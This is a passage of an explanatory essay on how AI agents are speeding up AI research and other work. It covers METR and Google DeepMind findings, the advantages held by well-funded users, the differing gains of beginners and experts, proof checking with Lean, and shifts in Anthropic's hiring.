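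The estimate of labour needed depends heavily on how much faster overall progress is assumed to be. If methods and computing power normally contribute equally, doubling the speed of overall progress requires methods to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the labour. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's comparison with other companies, methods improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 3.2 times the labour. The staff's figure of 12 times is weak support for the higher estimate because it is a self-report, and similar self-reports by developers in METR's study were wrong.

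A tenfold gain would also leave researchers a tenth of the time they used to have per project for everything they still do, including checking. They could manage this if other agents did most of the checking, or if they accepted a lot of work without reading it. METR found that AI can't yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers reported signs that it soon might.

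In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

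In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile fully with the October report. That report covered a longer period, so a recent change might not have shown up in it, and AI can be important to a company's work without making it progress faster than before. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that would show which explanation is right. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also used different indexes, so the contrast between them may partly come from how they measured progress.

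### Who gains most?

Money matters most when a program can check whether a result is good. If each $10 run independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, someone with $100 has about a 10% chance of solving it, and someone with $5,000 has more than a 99% chance. Without such a program, the extra money mostly buys more drafts to read. AI companies have a further advantage because they can use models they haven't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that they also run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does.

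Beginners can save the most hours. An expert might do a statistical analysis in ten hours alone or three with an agent. A beginner might need 200 hours to learn how to do the same analysis, but could produce it in five with an agent. The beginner would save 195 hours and the expert seven. But if three in ten of the agent's drafts contain a serious mistake that only the expert would notice, three in ten of the beginner's results will be wrong. This matters less for a website, where many faults are visible, than for an analysis that somebody will use to choose a medical treatment.

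A mechanical check can supply some of the judgement that a beginner lacks. In 1908, a prize of 100,000 marks was announced for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People submitted 621 incorrect proofs in the first year, and somebody had to find the mistakes. An amateur with an agent could now produce that many in a few days, but could also run them through the proof checker Lean and throw away the ones that failed. The amateur would still need to understand the formal statement well enough to know what they had proved.

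Experts have the clearest advantage in open-ended work. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can survey a body of research in minutes, but that the survey's value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it. He adds that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, where human direction is most valuable. Schwartz's paper is a good example. Someone without his training could have stopped at an early draft with attractive graphs and a wrong formula.

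Experience doesn't guarantee a gain, though. The developers in METR's study knew their projects very well and were still slower with the AI tools of early 2025. An expert who works quickly without AI has less time to save and notices more faults to repair.

Hiring offers some indirect evidence. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than they used to, and that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement rather than specialist technical knowledge or implementation skill. The change coincided with the growth in agents' working hours, but the company was changing in many other ways. If other employers do the same, fewer people may get the practice that usually builds judgement. Some of Anthropic's engineers already worry about losing the skills they need to criticise code. One said that when producing output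 is so easy, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something".
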